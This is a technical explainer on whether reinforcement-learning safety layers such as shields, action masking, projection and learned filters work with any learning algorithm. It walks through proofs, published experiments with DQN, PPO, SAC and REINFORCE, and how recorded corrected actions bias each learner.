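# Testing whether a safety layer works with any learning algorithm

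## Learning algorithms, safety layers and what is being tested

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. A safety layer is a component outside the learning algorithm that checks the agent's actions. It may block an unsafe action, replace it with a safe one, or lower the agent's reward for proposing it. Engineers want such layers for robots, vehicles and cooling plants, where one bad trial can wreck equipment or hurt someone. Designers often say that their safety layer is algorithm-agnostic, meaning that it works with any learning algorithm, because it handles only the actions the algorithm outputs. Judging this claim requires some knowledge of how learning algorithms (learners, for short) differ and of the few places where a layer can act on them.

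### A robot on a table

In a simple example, a small robot moves around a table top marked out in squares, with a charging dock near one edge. The robot's *state* is the square it stands on. Its *actions* are moving north, south, east or west. After each action, the environment returns a new state and a *reward*, which is a number: +10 for reaching the dock, −10 for falling off the table, and 0 for anything else. An *episode* is one attempt, which ends when the robot reaches the dock or falls off.

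A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. OpenAI's tutorial *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL* distinguishes deterministic policies, which give one fixed action per state, from stochastic ones, which draw an action at random according to set probabilities. A *value function* estimates how much reward will follow from a state if the agent follows a given policy. Learners usually discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor such as 0.9 for each step of delay. With that factor, a square one step from the dock has value 10 under a policy that heads straight there, and a square two steps away has value 9. Many learners estimate the action-value function, or Q-function, which scores each action in each state. On an edge square, the Q-value of stepping over the edge is −10.

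Actions can also be continuous. If the robot accepts any speed command between −1 and 1 metre per second, it has infinitely many possible actions. OpenAI notes that some families of learning algorithms need substantial rework to handle continuous actions, or do not apply to them at all.

Training involves chance at many points, such as the neural network's starting weights and the random moves the agent makes to explore. A *seed* is the number that fixes those choices for one training run. Two runs that differ only in their seed can produce quite different policies, so researchers compare results over several seeds. Even the same seed does not ensure the same run. Stable Baselines3's *RL Algorithms*, the documentation of a library of ready-made learners, warns that results can differ between software releases and between ordinary processors and graphics chips.

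Without outside help, the robot learns about the edge by going over it. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, point out that adding a penalty to the reward does not prevent this, because the agent has to break the rule often enough for the penalty to affect its learned values. This is the argument for putting a safety layer between the agent and the table.

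### How the common learners learn

Learning algorithms differ mainly in what data they can use. An on-policy learner updates only from actions that its current policy chose. An off-policy learner can also use actions chosen in other ways, such as those logged from an older policy. According to OpenAI's *Part 2: Kinds of RL Algorithms*, methods that adjust a policy directly are almost always on-policy, and methods that learn a Q-function are almost always off-policy. Q-function methods get more out of each trial but tend to be less stable.

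**REINFORCE** runs an episode with the current policy, then makes each action it took more or less probable depending on the return that followed. It learns only a policy, according to O'Reilly's *9. Algorithm Summary*, from a textbook on deep reinforcement learning.

**A2C** learns a policy and a value function together. It compares an action's outcome with the estimated value of the state and shifts the policy toward actions that did better than expected.

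**PPO** works in much the same way but discourages large changes to the policy. In each round, it collects new experience with the current policy and then optimises on that experience, a cycle that *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) sets out in pseudocode. Schulman and colleagues introduced the clipping rule that discourages large changes in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). Under this rule, once an action's probability has moved a set fraction away from its value when the data was collected, moving it further brings no gain.

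**DQN** trains a neural network to estimate the Q-function. It moves each estimate toward the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, and it can replay stored steps from any point in training. The agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, except when it acts randomly to explore.

**TD3** (Twin Delayed DDPG) builds on DDPG, an older algorithm that trains a deterministic policy and a Q-function together, adjusting the policy to output the action the Q-function scores highest. TD3 uses two Q-functions and takes the lower of their estimates to counter overestimation. It also updates the policy less often than the Q-functions.

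**SAC** also reuses old data, but its policy is stochastic. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues built it in *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) to maximise both reward and randomness, so that the agent succeeds "while acting as randomly as possible". The later *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) describes the stochastic policy as the main difference from DDPG.

| Learner | Data | Policy | Actions |
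|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | On-policy | Stochastic | Discrete or continuous |
| A2C | On-policy | Stochastic | Discrete or continuous |
| PPO | On-policy | Stochastic | Discrete or continuous |
| DQN | Off-policy | Deterministic, plus random exploration | Discrete |
| DDPG | Off-policy | Deterministic, plus random exploration | Continuous |
| TD3 | Off-policy | Deterministic, plus random exploration | Continuous |
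| SAC | Off-policy | Stochastic | Continuous |

These are the standard versions. Variants exist that cross the lines, such as a SAC for discrete actions.

### Where the layer sits and what it does

Training repeats a loop in which the agent reads the state, the policy picks an action, the environment carries it out and returns a reward and a new state, and the learner updates. A safety layer can act after the policy picks an action, checking it and changing it if necessary before it reaches the environment, or it can act beforehand by giving the agent a list of safe actions to pick from. What the learner should record after a correction is a separate and important design choice.

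*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts safety layers by how they change the action. It starts from a safety function that returns 1 if it can verify that an action is safe in a given state and 0 otherwise. The function may reject a harmless action but must never pass a dangerous one.

*Replacement* substitutes a safe action for the unsafe one. If the agent commands the robot to drive at full speed toward the edge, the layer brakes instead. The safe action need not resemble the one the agent proposed. It can come from a fixed backup controller, as in this example, or be drawn at random from the safe actions.

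*Projection* replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. If the robot chooses to move toward the edge at 1 metre per second and the fastest safe speed is 0.4, the layer reduces the speed to 0.4. This requires a way to measure the distance between actions. Speeds can be compared this way, but a list of moves often can't, since north is no closer a substitute for east than south is.

*Masking* removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. When a robot stands at the eastern edge, for example, masking removes the option to move east, and the agent chooses from the remaining actions.

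Replacement and projection are applied after the policy chooses an action, while masking is applied before. Replacement needs the safety function to identify only one safe action, but masking needs it to identify all or a good part of the safe set in every state. With discrete actions, the computation needed to find that set grows in proportion to the number of actions.

### Why some learners take a list of allowed actions

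A learner with discrete actions computes a number for each action, so it is easy to rule some actions out. Suppose PPO gives the robot at the eastern edge probabilities of 0.6 for east, 0.2 for north and 0.1 each for south and west. The mask sets east to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one, giving 0.5 for north and 0.25 each for south and west.

DQN must apply the mask both when the agent picks the action with the highest Q-value and when the update looks up the best action in the next state. Suppose the network wrongly scores the step over the edge at 8 and the best safe action at 5. With a discount of 0.9 and no immediate reward, an update without the mask would pull the previous square's value toward 7.2 instead of the correct target of 4.5. The error would also be slow to go away, because the layer never lets the robot take the step that would correct it.

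With continuous actions, a safety layer has no list from which to remove the unsafe ones. The policy outputs a speed, or a bell curve over speeds, and the layer would have to reshape that output to fit a safe range that changes from state to state. Krasowski and colleagues reviewed 620 papers from a database search, kept 47 that offered hard safety guarantees, and found masking only where the actions were discrete. They then proposed a continuous version, which stretches or shrinks the full range of actions onto the safe range. It requires both ranges to be boxes with the same centre, and the table shows the effect of this restriction. Near the edge, the robot may safely go at anything from −1 (full reverse) to 0.4. A range centred on zero has to stop at −0.4 on the other side, so the robot loses most of its ability to back away quickly.

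Software also divides algorithms by whether they take discrete or continuous actions. Stable Baselines3 lists ordinary PPO for both, its maskable PPO for discrete kinds only, and SAC and TD3 for continuous actions only. A team whose safety layer produces a list of allowed actions therefore cannot attach it to SAC as it stands. The claim that the layer works with any learner fails before training begins, because of the action type and not because of safety.

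### From shields to the present

The word *shield* comes from formal methods, the study of how to prove that systems behave as specified. Bloem and colleagues proposed shields in 2015 as runtime guards for reactive systems, which respond continually to inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017; published at AAAI 2018) applied the idea to learning agents. Its shield is built from a rough model of the environment and a safety rule written in temporal logic, a language for statements about what must always or never happen over time. An algorithm uses these to set up a game with the environment as the agent's opponent, then finds every state from which the agent can stay safe whatever the opponent does. The shield permits exactly the actions that keep the agent within those states.

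The shield can block an action because of what it could cause later. In one example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a tank holds 100 litres, water can flow in at up to 2 litres a second, and a valve must stay open for three seconds once opened. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, even though the tank is not yet full. They described placing the shield either before or after the agent in the loop.

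Dalal and colleagues, at the Technion and Google DeepMind, took a different route in 2018 and gave up the hand-written model. For each task they ran 1,000 episodes of random actions and trained a small neural network to predict how an action would change a safety-relevant quantity, such as distance to a wall, over one time step. Their layer then solves a small problem at every step: find the action closest to the proposed one for which the prediction stays within the limit. Because the prediction is linear in the action, and on the assumption that at most one limit binds at a time, the answer is a short formula. If *a* is the proposed action, *c* the current reading, *C* the limit and *g* the predicted change per unit of action, the layer outputs

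a − λg, where λ = max(0, (g·a + c − C) / (g·g)).

If the robot is 0.7 metres from the middle of the table, the limit is 0.9 metres and each step lasts half a second, then *g* is 0.5. A commanded speed of 1 metre per second would take the robot to 1.2 metres. The formula gives λ = 0.3 / 0.25 = 1.2 and a corrected speed of 1 − 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.4 metres per second, so the robot ends the step exactly at the limit.

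In four simulated tasks with ten seeds each, the agent with this layer never broke a limit, while agents with only reward penalties broke limits many times. This is a good empirical result, but it is weaker than a shield's guarantee, which is proven to hold as long as the model is correct. The layer relies on a learned prediction, which can be wrong in states that the random episodes never reached.

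*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review article in *Communications of the ACM* by Bettina Könighofer, Roderick Bloem and three colleagues, covers shields that limit the probability of harm when it can't be ruled out. In one demonstration, a delivery drone flies between buildings in wind, and the shield blocks any action that would push the risk of a crash within 20 steps above a threshold. Drones with thresholds of 3 and 5 per cent learned faster and earned more reward than drones with no shield or with a shield that allowed no risk. The review acknowledges that shields depend on a correct model, and that current methods handle billions of states while real applications may need far more. Newer papers on shields include *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

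The claims of generality in this literature are broader than the tests behind them. Alshiekh and colleagues call their guarantees agnostic "to an extent" to the learner. They tested DQN and two simpler relatives, Q-learning and Sarsa, all of which learn action values over discrete actions. Dalal and colleagues write that their layer "can be plugged into any other continuous control algorithm", and they tested it with DDPG. The drone demonstrations in the 2025 review used maskable PPO. Krasowski and colleagues tested more learners (TD3, SAC, DQN and two versions of PPO), with ten seeds each, but on only two control tasks. None of the four ran A2C or REINFORCE. These tests leave open how well a layer that has worked with one learner will work with another.

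## What "works with any learner" can mean

Designers who call a safety layer algorithm-agnostic may be claiming any of four things. The first is that the layer connects to any learner without changes to the learning code. The second is that it prevents violations with any learner. The third is that any learner still learns the task well under it. The fourth is that any agent trained under it stays safe after the layer is removed. A layer can meet one of these claims and fail another, so each needs its own evidence.

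### Four claims that come apart

Whether a safety layer can be connected to a learner depends mostly on software. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a Python library that attaches a shield to a simulated environment, either by masking actions or by replacing them. The masking version works only with learners that accept a mask. They call the replacement version "compatible with any RL algorithm", but add that the corrections may bias what the learner learns.

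A safety layer that works with several learners may still have to be connected to them in different ways. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares PPO and SAC with SHAC, a learner that uses gradients computed through the simulator. PPO and SAC rely on the probability of each action, which causes trouble if the safeguard replaces actions inside the policy. So for those two, the researchers put the safeguard after the policy and gave the learner no information about it.

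A layer that connects to every learner may protect none of them. Suppose the layer for the robot on the table holds a map that is one square too wide. It can take in any action from any learner and pass an action on, but it lets every learner drive the robot off the eastern edge.

A layer can also prevent every violation but ruin the task. For example, a layer that allows only braking keeps the robot safe, but the robot never reaches its dock. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) gives a more realistic example, in which a shield keeps a simulated rover from running out of fuel by making it turn back before it gets too far from a recharging station. In very short episodes, the shielded rover never reached its goal, while an unshielded rover that risked running out of fuel often got there in under 13 steps. The difference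 faded with longer episodes.

Success under a layer does not guarantee safety without it either. Suppose the dock lies just north of an edge square, and the robot on that square commands a move east, over the edge. The layer replaces east with north, the robot docks, and the learner credits "east" with the reward of 10. The robot now docks every time with the layer on, but if someone switches the layer off, it will fall over the edge. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this and require their replacement shield to stay on after training, even if the learner receives a penalty for each corrected action, because the final policy may still choose those actions.

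### The argument that every policy is safe

Of the four claims, the one about preventing violations has the best support, because it can be proved under certain conditions. A state is secure if the agent can avoid harm from there forever, whatever the environment does. The proof rests on four premises.

1. The layer's model includes everything that the environment can do.
2. Every action passes through the layer before it takes effect.
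3. In every secure state the layer has at least one action to allow, and any action it allows leads only to secure states.
4. The agent starts in a secure state.

The agent starts in a secure state. Its first action passes through the layer, so the next state is secure too, and the same reasoning applies to every later step. The argument holds however the agent picks its actions, whether its policy is fully trained, half trained or random.

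*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent with a perfect filter stays in the largest possible set of secure states, whatever sequence of policies any learning algorithm produces. A perfect filter changes an action only if the action would take the agent out of that set. Tests with a handful of learners could not establish this result, so the practical question is whether the proof's premises hold.

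**The model.** The first premise is the hardest to check, since designers can't list what they haven't thought of. Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield from a game in which the agent counts as the winner as soon as the environment does something the model rules out. Every action is then acceptable. This convention is sensible for a proof, which can't cover an environment that nobody described. But if it is implemented literally, the shield stops protecting the agent just when something unexpected has happened.

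If the model is wrong, the test results also depend on the learner. Suppose the map of the table is wrong only at the north-east corner. A learner that settles early on a direct route to the dock may never go there and so have no violations, while one that explores more widely will run into the error. Their records would differ even though the safety layer is the same, and neither record would be evidence of how the layer works with learners in general.

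One premise is that the safety layer checks every action, and whether it does depends on details of the code. DDPG and TD3 explore by adding random noise to the action that the policy outputs. If the programmer adds the noise after the safety layer, a speed that the layer has cut to 0.4 metres per second can reach the motor as 0.5. With masking, the learner's own action-selection routine enforces the limits. DQN's random exploratory moves must also come from the list of allowed actions, and a learner that ignores the list has no protection. Replacement is more robust because the final choice of action is made outside the learner.

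**A safe action in every state.** Shields meet this premise by planning ahead, as with the valve on the water tank. If the environment offers no way to stay entirely safe, the designer has to accept some risk. The library from Pranger and Könighofer classifies a state as dangerous when no action meets the chosen risk limit, and allows the least risky actions there. The fourth premise, which is closely related, is that every training episode starts in a secure state. Oh and colleagues assume this, so their theorem doesn't cover a robot that is already sliding toward the edge when someone switches it on.

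The conclusion needs more care when the layer tolerates some risk. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of an action as the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. Their shield allows any action whose risk is at or below a threshold. But a learner may not behave as safely as possible afterwards. Suppose each move along the slippery edge of the table carries a 1 per cent chance of a fall, the robot can always retreat, and the threshold is 1 per cent. The shield allows every such move. A robot that makes 100 of them falls with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, while a robot that moves away from the edge at once hardly ever falls. When the threshold on each action is above zero, the total risk depends on the policy, and therefore on the learner.

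*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* closes this gap with a budget for the whole episode. The shield keeps track of how much probability of violation remains, and it allows only those choices whose worst-case expected use stays within that amount. If the robot starts with a budget of 5 per cent and makes a move with a 1 per cent chance of a fall, the budget *v* that remains must satisfy

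0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × *v* ≤ 0.05,

which gives *v* of about 4.04 per cent. After five such moves only about 0.1 per cent is left, and the robot can't simply make a sixth. Every policy that obeys this shield meets the overall limit. The price is a more awkward connection, because the agent must now also decide how to spread its budget over possible next states. The researchers trained with PPO and wrote a special rule for making that choice.

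### What theory offers on learning the task

A proof of safety does not establish that the agent learns anything useful. The separate argument for that depends on an assumption about the learner. Alshiekh and colleagues observe that an environment and its shield together form another ordinary environment, so a learner that is guaranteed to converge in ordinary environments will also converge in this one.

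The shield's rule for choosing a replacement must not change over time, and the learner must in general observe the shield's internal state as well as the environment's. In the water-tank example, if the learner observes only the water level, the command to close the valve will sometimes work and sometimes not, with nothing in its observations to explain the difference.

Oh and colleagues go further and prove that a policy that is optimal in the filtered environment earns as much as the best safe policy could when it is run through the same perfect filter. They also report zero violations during training on Safety Gymnasium, a suite of simulated tasks, with final performance that matched or exceeded that of unfiltered agents. Like the earlier convergence result, theirs applies only to algorithms that already converge on problems without a filter. DQN, PPO and SAC with neural networks have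 no general guarantee of convergence, so the theorem gives little indication of whether training will succeed with the learners that engineers actually use.

*ProSh* (2025) similarly guarantees safety under broader conditions than near-optimal performance. It leaves the choice of update rule open, naming PPO and A2C among the options, and gives a safety guarantee for the policy at every step. Its result on near-optimal performance covers only deterministic environments and requires an error term to shrink toward zero, which exact Q-learning with enough exploration would achieve.

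Small details of the setup can change how well even a single learner performs. On one of the grids that Alshiekh and colleagues used, a Q-learning agent found the best path only when it could submit a ranking of three actions and received no penalty for corrected ones. With a single action per step, or with penalties, it settled on a worse path, though all the shielded versions were safe.

### Layers learned from data

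The proof for shields doesn't extend to a layer that has learned from examples what is dangerous, because such a layer can't be assumed to be right in every situation. It is likely to be right in situations that resemble its training data, but how often the agent leaves those situations depends on the learner.

Suppose a learned layer misjudges one corner of the table. Over 100,000 steps, a learner that visits that corner on 1 step in 10,000 meets the error about ten times, while one that visits it on 1 step in 100 meets it about 1,000 times. A test with the first learner would therefore underestimate the second learner's failures about a hundredfold, even though the layer is the same. The layer from Dalal and colleagues could have this problem because it learned only from random actions.

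A safety layer depends more closely on the learner if the layer keeps learning during training. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) retrains its filter each round using the current model of the environment and the previous round's control policy, so a different learner will lead to a different filter. *FAITH* (2026) also learns a filter and reports signs of this effect. When the researchers removed the part of the method that lets PPO adapt to the filter, reward fell and safety got slightly worse. They suggest that the policy proposed more unsafe actions, which filled the stored data and made a good filter harder to learn.

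There is some evidence on the other side. *FAITH* also reports freezing a finished filter and training PPO through it. The results were similar to those of the full method in both test environments, with safety scores of 99.98 and 100 per cent. The test shows that the filter can be reused in a new training run, but because the new learner was PPO again, it does not show whether the filter would work with SAC or TD3.

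A shield learned from data can still come with a guarantee for all policies. *Robust Shielding* samples every action in every state before any agent is trained, so the learner has no influence on the data. It then uses a range for each probability instead of a single estimate. The ranges are set so that, with 95 per cent confidence, they all contain the true values. If they do, every policy that obeys the shield meets the required safety level. Shields built from single estimates often missed that level when samples were few.

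With too few samples, that approach produced ranges so wide that no shield could meet the target. No number of samples can prove that an unseen event is impossible, so the designer must either know in advance which transitions can occur or assume a minimum probability for any that can. A complete sweep of this kind is feasible for a small grid or a simple game but not for a robot with a camera, and most learned layers rely on whatever data the agent happens to collect.

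### Obeying the shield and reaching the goal

Carr and colleagues make an unusually clear case for separating the claims, because they prove one theorem about avoiding harm and another about reaching the goal. They also test five learners. Their agents can't see the full state. A robot might know only that it is on one of two squares, one at the eastern edge and one further in. The shield lists every square the robot could be on and allows an action only if it is safe from all of them. Here it would forbid a move east because the robot could be at the edge, even though it may well have room to move.

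The avoidance theorem covers every policy that obeys the shield, so the agent never enters a forbidden state, whatever the learner. But a shield that only enforces avoidance may eventually block every action, and it doesn't keep the agent out of dead ends. Carr and colleagues therefore use shields that also keep the agent in states from which it can still reach its goal.

Their theorem about the goal also requires the policy to be *fair*, meaning that in any state the agent visits infinitely often, it takes every allowed action infinitely often. A policy that gives each allowed action some positive probability is fair. A greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimated value, may not be. For example, the robot's highest-scoring action may be north on one square in the middle of the table and south on the square directly north of it. Under a greedy policy, the robot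 will then move between the two squares forever and never dock, even though it obeys the shield at every step.

Even in theory, this theorem's guarantee about the goal does not cover every learner. REINFORCE, PPO and discrete SAC normally qualify because they give every allowed action some probability, though training can push it very close to zero. DQN qualifies while it makes random exploratory moves, but may stop qualifying when the engineer turns exploration off for deployment.

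Fairness is a weak guarantee because it sets no limit on the number of steps. In *Evade*, a task in which the agent must reach an exit before a faster robot catches it, a policy that chose at random reached the exit only 8 per cent of the time with the shield and about 1 per cent without it.

The two theorems also rest on different assumptions about the model. Both need only a list of possible transitions, not exact probabilities. For avoidance, the list must include every transition that can happen. It may also include some that can't, which only makes the shield more cautious. For reaching the goal, the list must be exactly right. If it includes an impossible transition, that transition could be the only path to the dock, and the shield would then lead the robot to wait for something that can't occur.

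### What the five-learner experiment measured

Carr and colleagues tested a shield that worked by masking on six grid tasks. Besides *Evade* and the refuelling rover, there were four tasks in which the agent had to slip past patrolling robots, intercept a fleeing robot, cross a maze of traps where its movement was uncertain, or collect valuable rocks while leaving dangerous ones. The learners were REINFORCE, DQN, PPO, a version of SAC for discrete actions, and DDQN, a variant of DQN that reduces its overestimates.

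The table of violations covers only REINFORCE. It gives counts over 5,000 episodes, averaged across the six tasks. An episode can contain at most one violation. The percentages are the counts divided by 5,000.

| Setting (REINFORCE) | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 (63%) | 1,023 (20%) |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 (37%) | 502 (10%) |
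| Shield removed gradually | 27 (0.5%) | 5 (0.1%) |

The avoidance theorem predicts the zeros. They confirm that the software works and that the model matched the simulator. Repeating the count for DQN or PPO would have further checked the code, but the theorem already covers those learners.

The theorem no longer applies once the shield is removed. In the sudden case, the shield was on for the first 1,000 episodes, so all 1,867 violations during training fell in the remaining 4,000, a rate of nearly one in two. After training, the agent still broke the rules in 502 of 5,000 episodes, about half as often as an agent that had never had a shield. In the gradual case, the probability that the shield acted fell from 1 to 0, which exposed the agent to a few penalties at a time. The count of 27 violations during training partly reflects the protection that remained. The 5 violations in 5,000 episodes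 after training are better evidence that the agent had learned to follow the rules without the shield. According to the paper's abstract, shielded agents "remain safe after initial learning", which is slightly too strong for the gradual case and much too strong for the sudden one.

It is unknown whether other learners would do as well. The paper says that its main observations generally hold for them, and the appendix has reward curves for DQN, DDQN, PPO and SAC in every task, with and without the shield. It shows the effects of removing the shield only for DQN and REINFORCE, and gives violation counts only for REINFORCE. There is good reason to expect differences, because training under a mask leaves the network's scores for forbidden actions uncorrected. Once the mask is removed, a greedy DQN agent with one such score too high will take that action every time it returns to the state, whereas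 a stochastic policy might take it only occasionally.

The learners also differed while the shield was on, though it generally sped up learning. In the maze, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield. With one, it survived to reach the exit after about 47 steps, so it saw the reward far more often. DQN and DDQN still struggled to find the best policy. Carr and colleagues suggest that these two learners may have had too little data to use the extra information about the agent's possible positions.

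The experiment can't show that the learning rule was to blame. REINFORCE trained for 5,000 episodes, which is up to 500,000 steps at the usual limit of 100 per episode, while the other four learners had 100,000 steps. DQN and DDQN used networks with one hidden layer, and the appendix lists no activation function for it. Without one, their estimates would have to be linear in the input. PPO had two hidden layers, and SAC had larger ones plus a memory of past observations, a clear advantage when the agent can't see the full state. The settings came mostly from the software's example files, and the researchers did not tune them for each learner and task. Each evaluation averaged ten episodes, but neither the paper nor its appendix gives the number of training runs, or seeds, used for the curves, so a single unlucky run could account for some of the gaps.

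### Which learners later shielding work tested

A follow-up paper, *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025), names the same five learners but does not fill these gaps. It studies how much computation shields require, which is the practical side of the first premise. On a maze with only 401 states, the older method had not finished after 100,000 seconds, while the new one took 1,605 seconds. The new method splits the maze into parts, computes a shield for each, and allows only the actions that all the shields accept.

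The new study reports violations in one table that does not separate the learners. Its figures for agents with no shield, 3,153 and 1,023, are identical to those for REINFORCE in 2022, although the new study has four kinds of task instead of six. The numbers were probably carried over, in which case they add nothing about other learners. The table is still useful for comparing shields. Both the single shield and the divided one prevented all violations, but during training 90 per cent of runs succeeded with the single shield and 75 per cent with the divided one. After training both reached 95 per cent.

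The 2026 papers with the broadest guarantees report narrow tests. *Robust Shielding* used PPO with three seeds. Pranger and Könighofer used PPO without a shield and maskable PPO with one, in two grid environments, and averaged five runs. They report results only for the masking version of the shield, not for the replacement version, the one they describe as compatible with any algorithm.

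## How a corrected action changes what each learner learns

Pranger and Könighofer warn that replacing a learner's actions may bias what it learns. The size of the bias depends on what the software records after a correction. The policy proposes one action but the layer executes another, and the reward and next state follow from the executed action. The learner updates from a learning tuple of state, action, reward and next state, which holds only one of the two actions.

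### Four records of the same step

Near the edge of the table, the robot can command any speed in [−1, 1], but only speeds in [−1, 0.2] are safe. In state *s* the policy outputs 0.8 and the layer executes 0.2. The robot arrives in state *s′* and, in this example, receives a reward of 0.5 for its progress. Krasowski and colleagues compare four ways of recording such a step. The penalty in the table below is the squared size of the correction, (0.8 − 0.2)² = 0.36.

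| What the software records | Learning tuple |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | (*s*, 0.8, 0.5, *s′*) |
| Executed action | (*s*, 0.2, 0.5, *s′*) |
| Proposed action with a penalty | (*s*, 0.8, 0.14, *s′*) |
| Both | (*s*, 0.8, 0.14, *s′*) and (*s*, 0.2, 0.5, *s′*) |

When the layer doesn't change an action, all four give the same tuple. With masking, the question doesn't arise, because the agent picks only from allowed actions and nothing needs correcting.

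The proposed-action tuple correctly describes the environment and the layer together, because commanding 0.8 on this square leads to *s′* when the layer is present. Driving at 0.2 leads to *s′* with or without the layer, so the executed-action tuple correctly describes the environment alone.

The penalty counters a side effect of projection called action aliasing, in which different proposals end in the same movement. Without the penalty, proposals of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 all earn 0.5, so the reward doesn't favor the safe one, 0.2. With the penalty, they earn 0.14, 0.41 and 0.5.

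The size of the penalty matters too. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained PPO to fly a simulated drone around a figure of eight, with five seeds per setting. Their layer made the smallest correction that kept the drone safe, and every episode began in a state that the layer could certify as safe. The penalty was the squared correction multiplied by a weight of 0.1, 1, 10 or 100. The average returns were 212.6, 214.1, 210.7 and 202.4, out of a possible 250. PPO trained without the layer or the penalty scored 200.2 when evaluated with the layer on. The first three scores differ by much less than the spread of about 14 across seeds and starting positions, but at a weight of 100 most of the advantage over PPO trained without the layer was gone. In the robot example, that weight would turn a reward of 0.5 into −35.5, so avoiding corrections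 would matter far more than reaching the dock.

### Learners that estimate action values

DQN, TD3 and SAC all train a Q-function, and the executed action is valid data for that purpose. If *s′* has an estimated value of 4 and the discount is 0.9, the tuple (*s*, 0.2, 0.5, *s′*) moves the estimate for action 0.2 toward 0.5 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.1, which is correct whoever chose the action. An off-policy learner already stores actions from older policies, so storing an action from the layer does no harm. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues suggest thinking of the layer as an expert whose choices the learner may store.

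If the software stores only executed actions, the Q-function gets no data from this state for speeds above 0.2, so its value for 0.8 is an extrapolation. If the estimates rise between −1 and 0.2, they may well keep rising beyond it, and TD3 will adjust its policy toward whatever speed scores highest. This is harmless when the action is executed, because the layer cuts 0.8 to 0.2 every time. The problem arises in the update, where TD3 values the next state using the Q-value of the action its policy would propose there. If that action is unsafe, the target contains a value that no experience supports. Passing the next action through the layer before looking up its value fixes this, but requires many more calls to the layer.

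Experts disagree about whether to store the proposed action or the executed one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends the executed action, because otherwise the value function "assigns outcomes to actions that were never actually applied". *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (2023) instead trained both the policy and the Q-function on proposed actions, treated projection as part of the environment, and found this a "surprisingly effective baseline". This approach also took less computation, since the projection runs only while the agent is collecting data, and it combined easily with SAC.

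The two positions are compatible because their Q-functions mean different things. When a learner trains on proposed actions, the Q-value of 0.8 is the value of *proposing* 0.8 with the layer in place, and it is correct as long as the rest of the update also uses proposed actions. The textbook's objection applies when someone reads that Q-value as the value of driving at 0.8. Training on executed actions and then looking up values for proposed ones does cause errors.

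Training on proposals also has a weakness, acknowledged in the benchmark. Every command from 0.2 to 1 produces the same result, so the true Q-function is flat over that range. TD3 improves its policy by following the slope of the Q-function. With no slope to follow, a policy that has drifted up to 0.8 can stay there indefinitely. The squared penalty restores a slope. At 0.8, that slope is −2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = −1.2, which pushes the command back toward the limit.

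Recording both tuples is also valid for these learners. The layer would have left a command of 0.2 unchanged, so the executed-action tuple describes the environment accurately with or without the layer. The learner gets one accurate tuple for 0.2 and a second, with a penalty, for 0.8.

### Why the executed action misleads PPO

PPO raises or lowers the probability of the recorded action according to how well the step turned out, rather than learning a value for each action. The calculation assumes that the current policy produced the recorded action with the probability the policy assigns to it. This assumption fails when the safety layer chose the action.

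The error is easy to calculate. Let the policy be a bell curve with mean *μ* = 0.6 and standard deviation *σ* = 0.2. At the start of an update, a recorded action *a* shifts the mean in proportion to

*A* × (*a* − *μ*) / *σ*²,

where *A*, the advantage, measures how much better the step went than the value function predicted. For the proposed action, 0.8, the factor multiplying *A* is 0.2 / 0.04 = 5. For the executed action, 0.2, it is −0.4 / 0.04 = −10. One step of experience therefore moves the mean in opposite directions, depending on which action the software wrote down.

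The robot drives at exactly 0.2 whenever the policy proposes anything above 0.2, which with this bell curve happens 97.7 per cent of the time. A small rise in the mean makes that slightly more likely, and the correct factor (the derivative of the logarithm of that probability with respect to the mean) is about 0.28. Individual proposed-action tuples give 5, −3 or some other number, but they average to the correct factor over all corrected steps. The executed-action tuple gives −10 every time, which has the wrong sign and is about 36 times too large in magnitude.

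The error's effect depends on how the step turned out. If the step went better than expected, the error pulls the mean down toward 0.2, which resembles imitating the layer and may even help. If the step went worse than expected, the error pushes the mean up, further into the forbidden range, and the layer has to intervene more often. Advantages come out positive and negative in roughly equal measure, so a team can't rely on the error to help.

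Learners that need the probability of the recorded action, namely REINFORCE, A2C and PPO, are at risk if they store the executed action instead of the proposed one. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues state that on-policy learners must store the proposed action, while off-policy learners may store either. This rule is a good guide, but Sarsa, one of the simple learners that Alshiekh and colleagues shielded, is on-policy and can also store executed actions. It learns action values, so recording executed actions teaches it the value of how the agent actually behaves with the layer on. SAC has a stochastic policy but avoids the problem because it computes probabilities for new actions drawn from its current policy, not for the stored ones.

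Some recent systems use both the proposed and the filtered action, each in a different part of training. In *FAITH*, PPO updates from the probabilities of its proposed actions and the returns earned under the filter, while the component that evaluates safety learns off-policy from stored data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) also uses PPO and keeps both actions, but adds a separate term to the training objective that draws proposals toward the filtered actions. The policy can then learn to imitate the filtered action without that action being treated as a sample from the policy itself.

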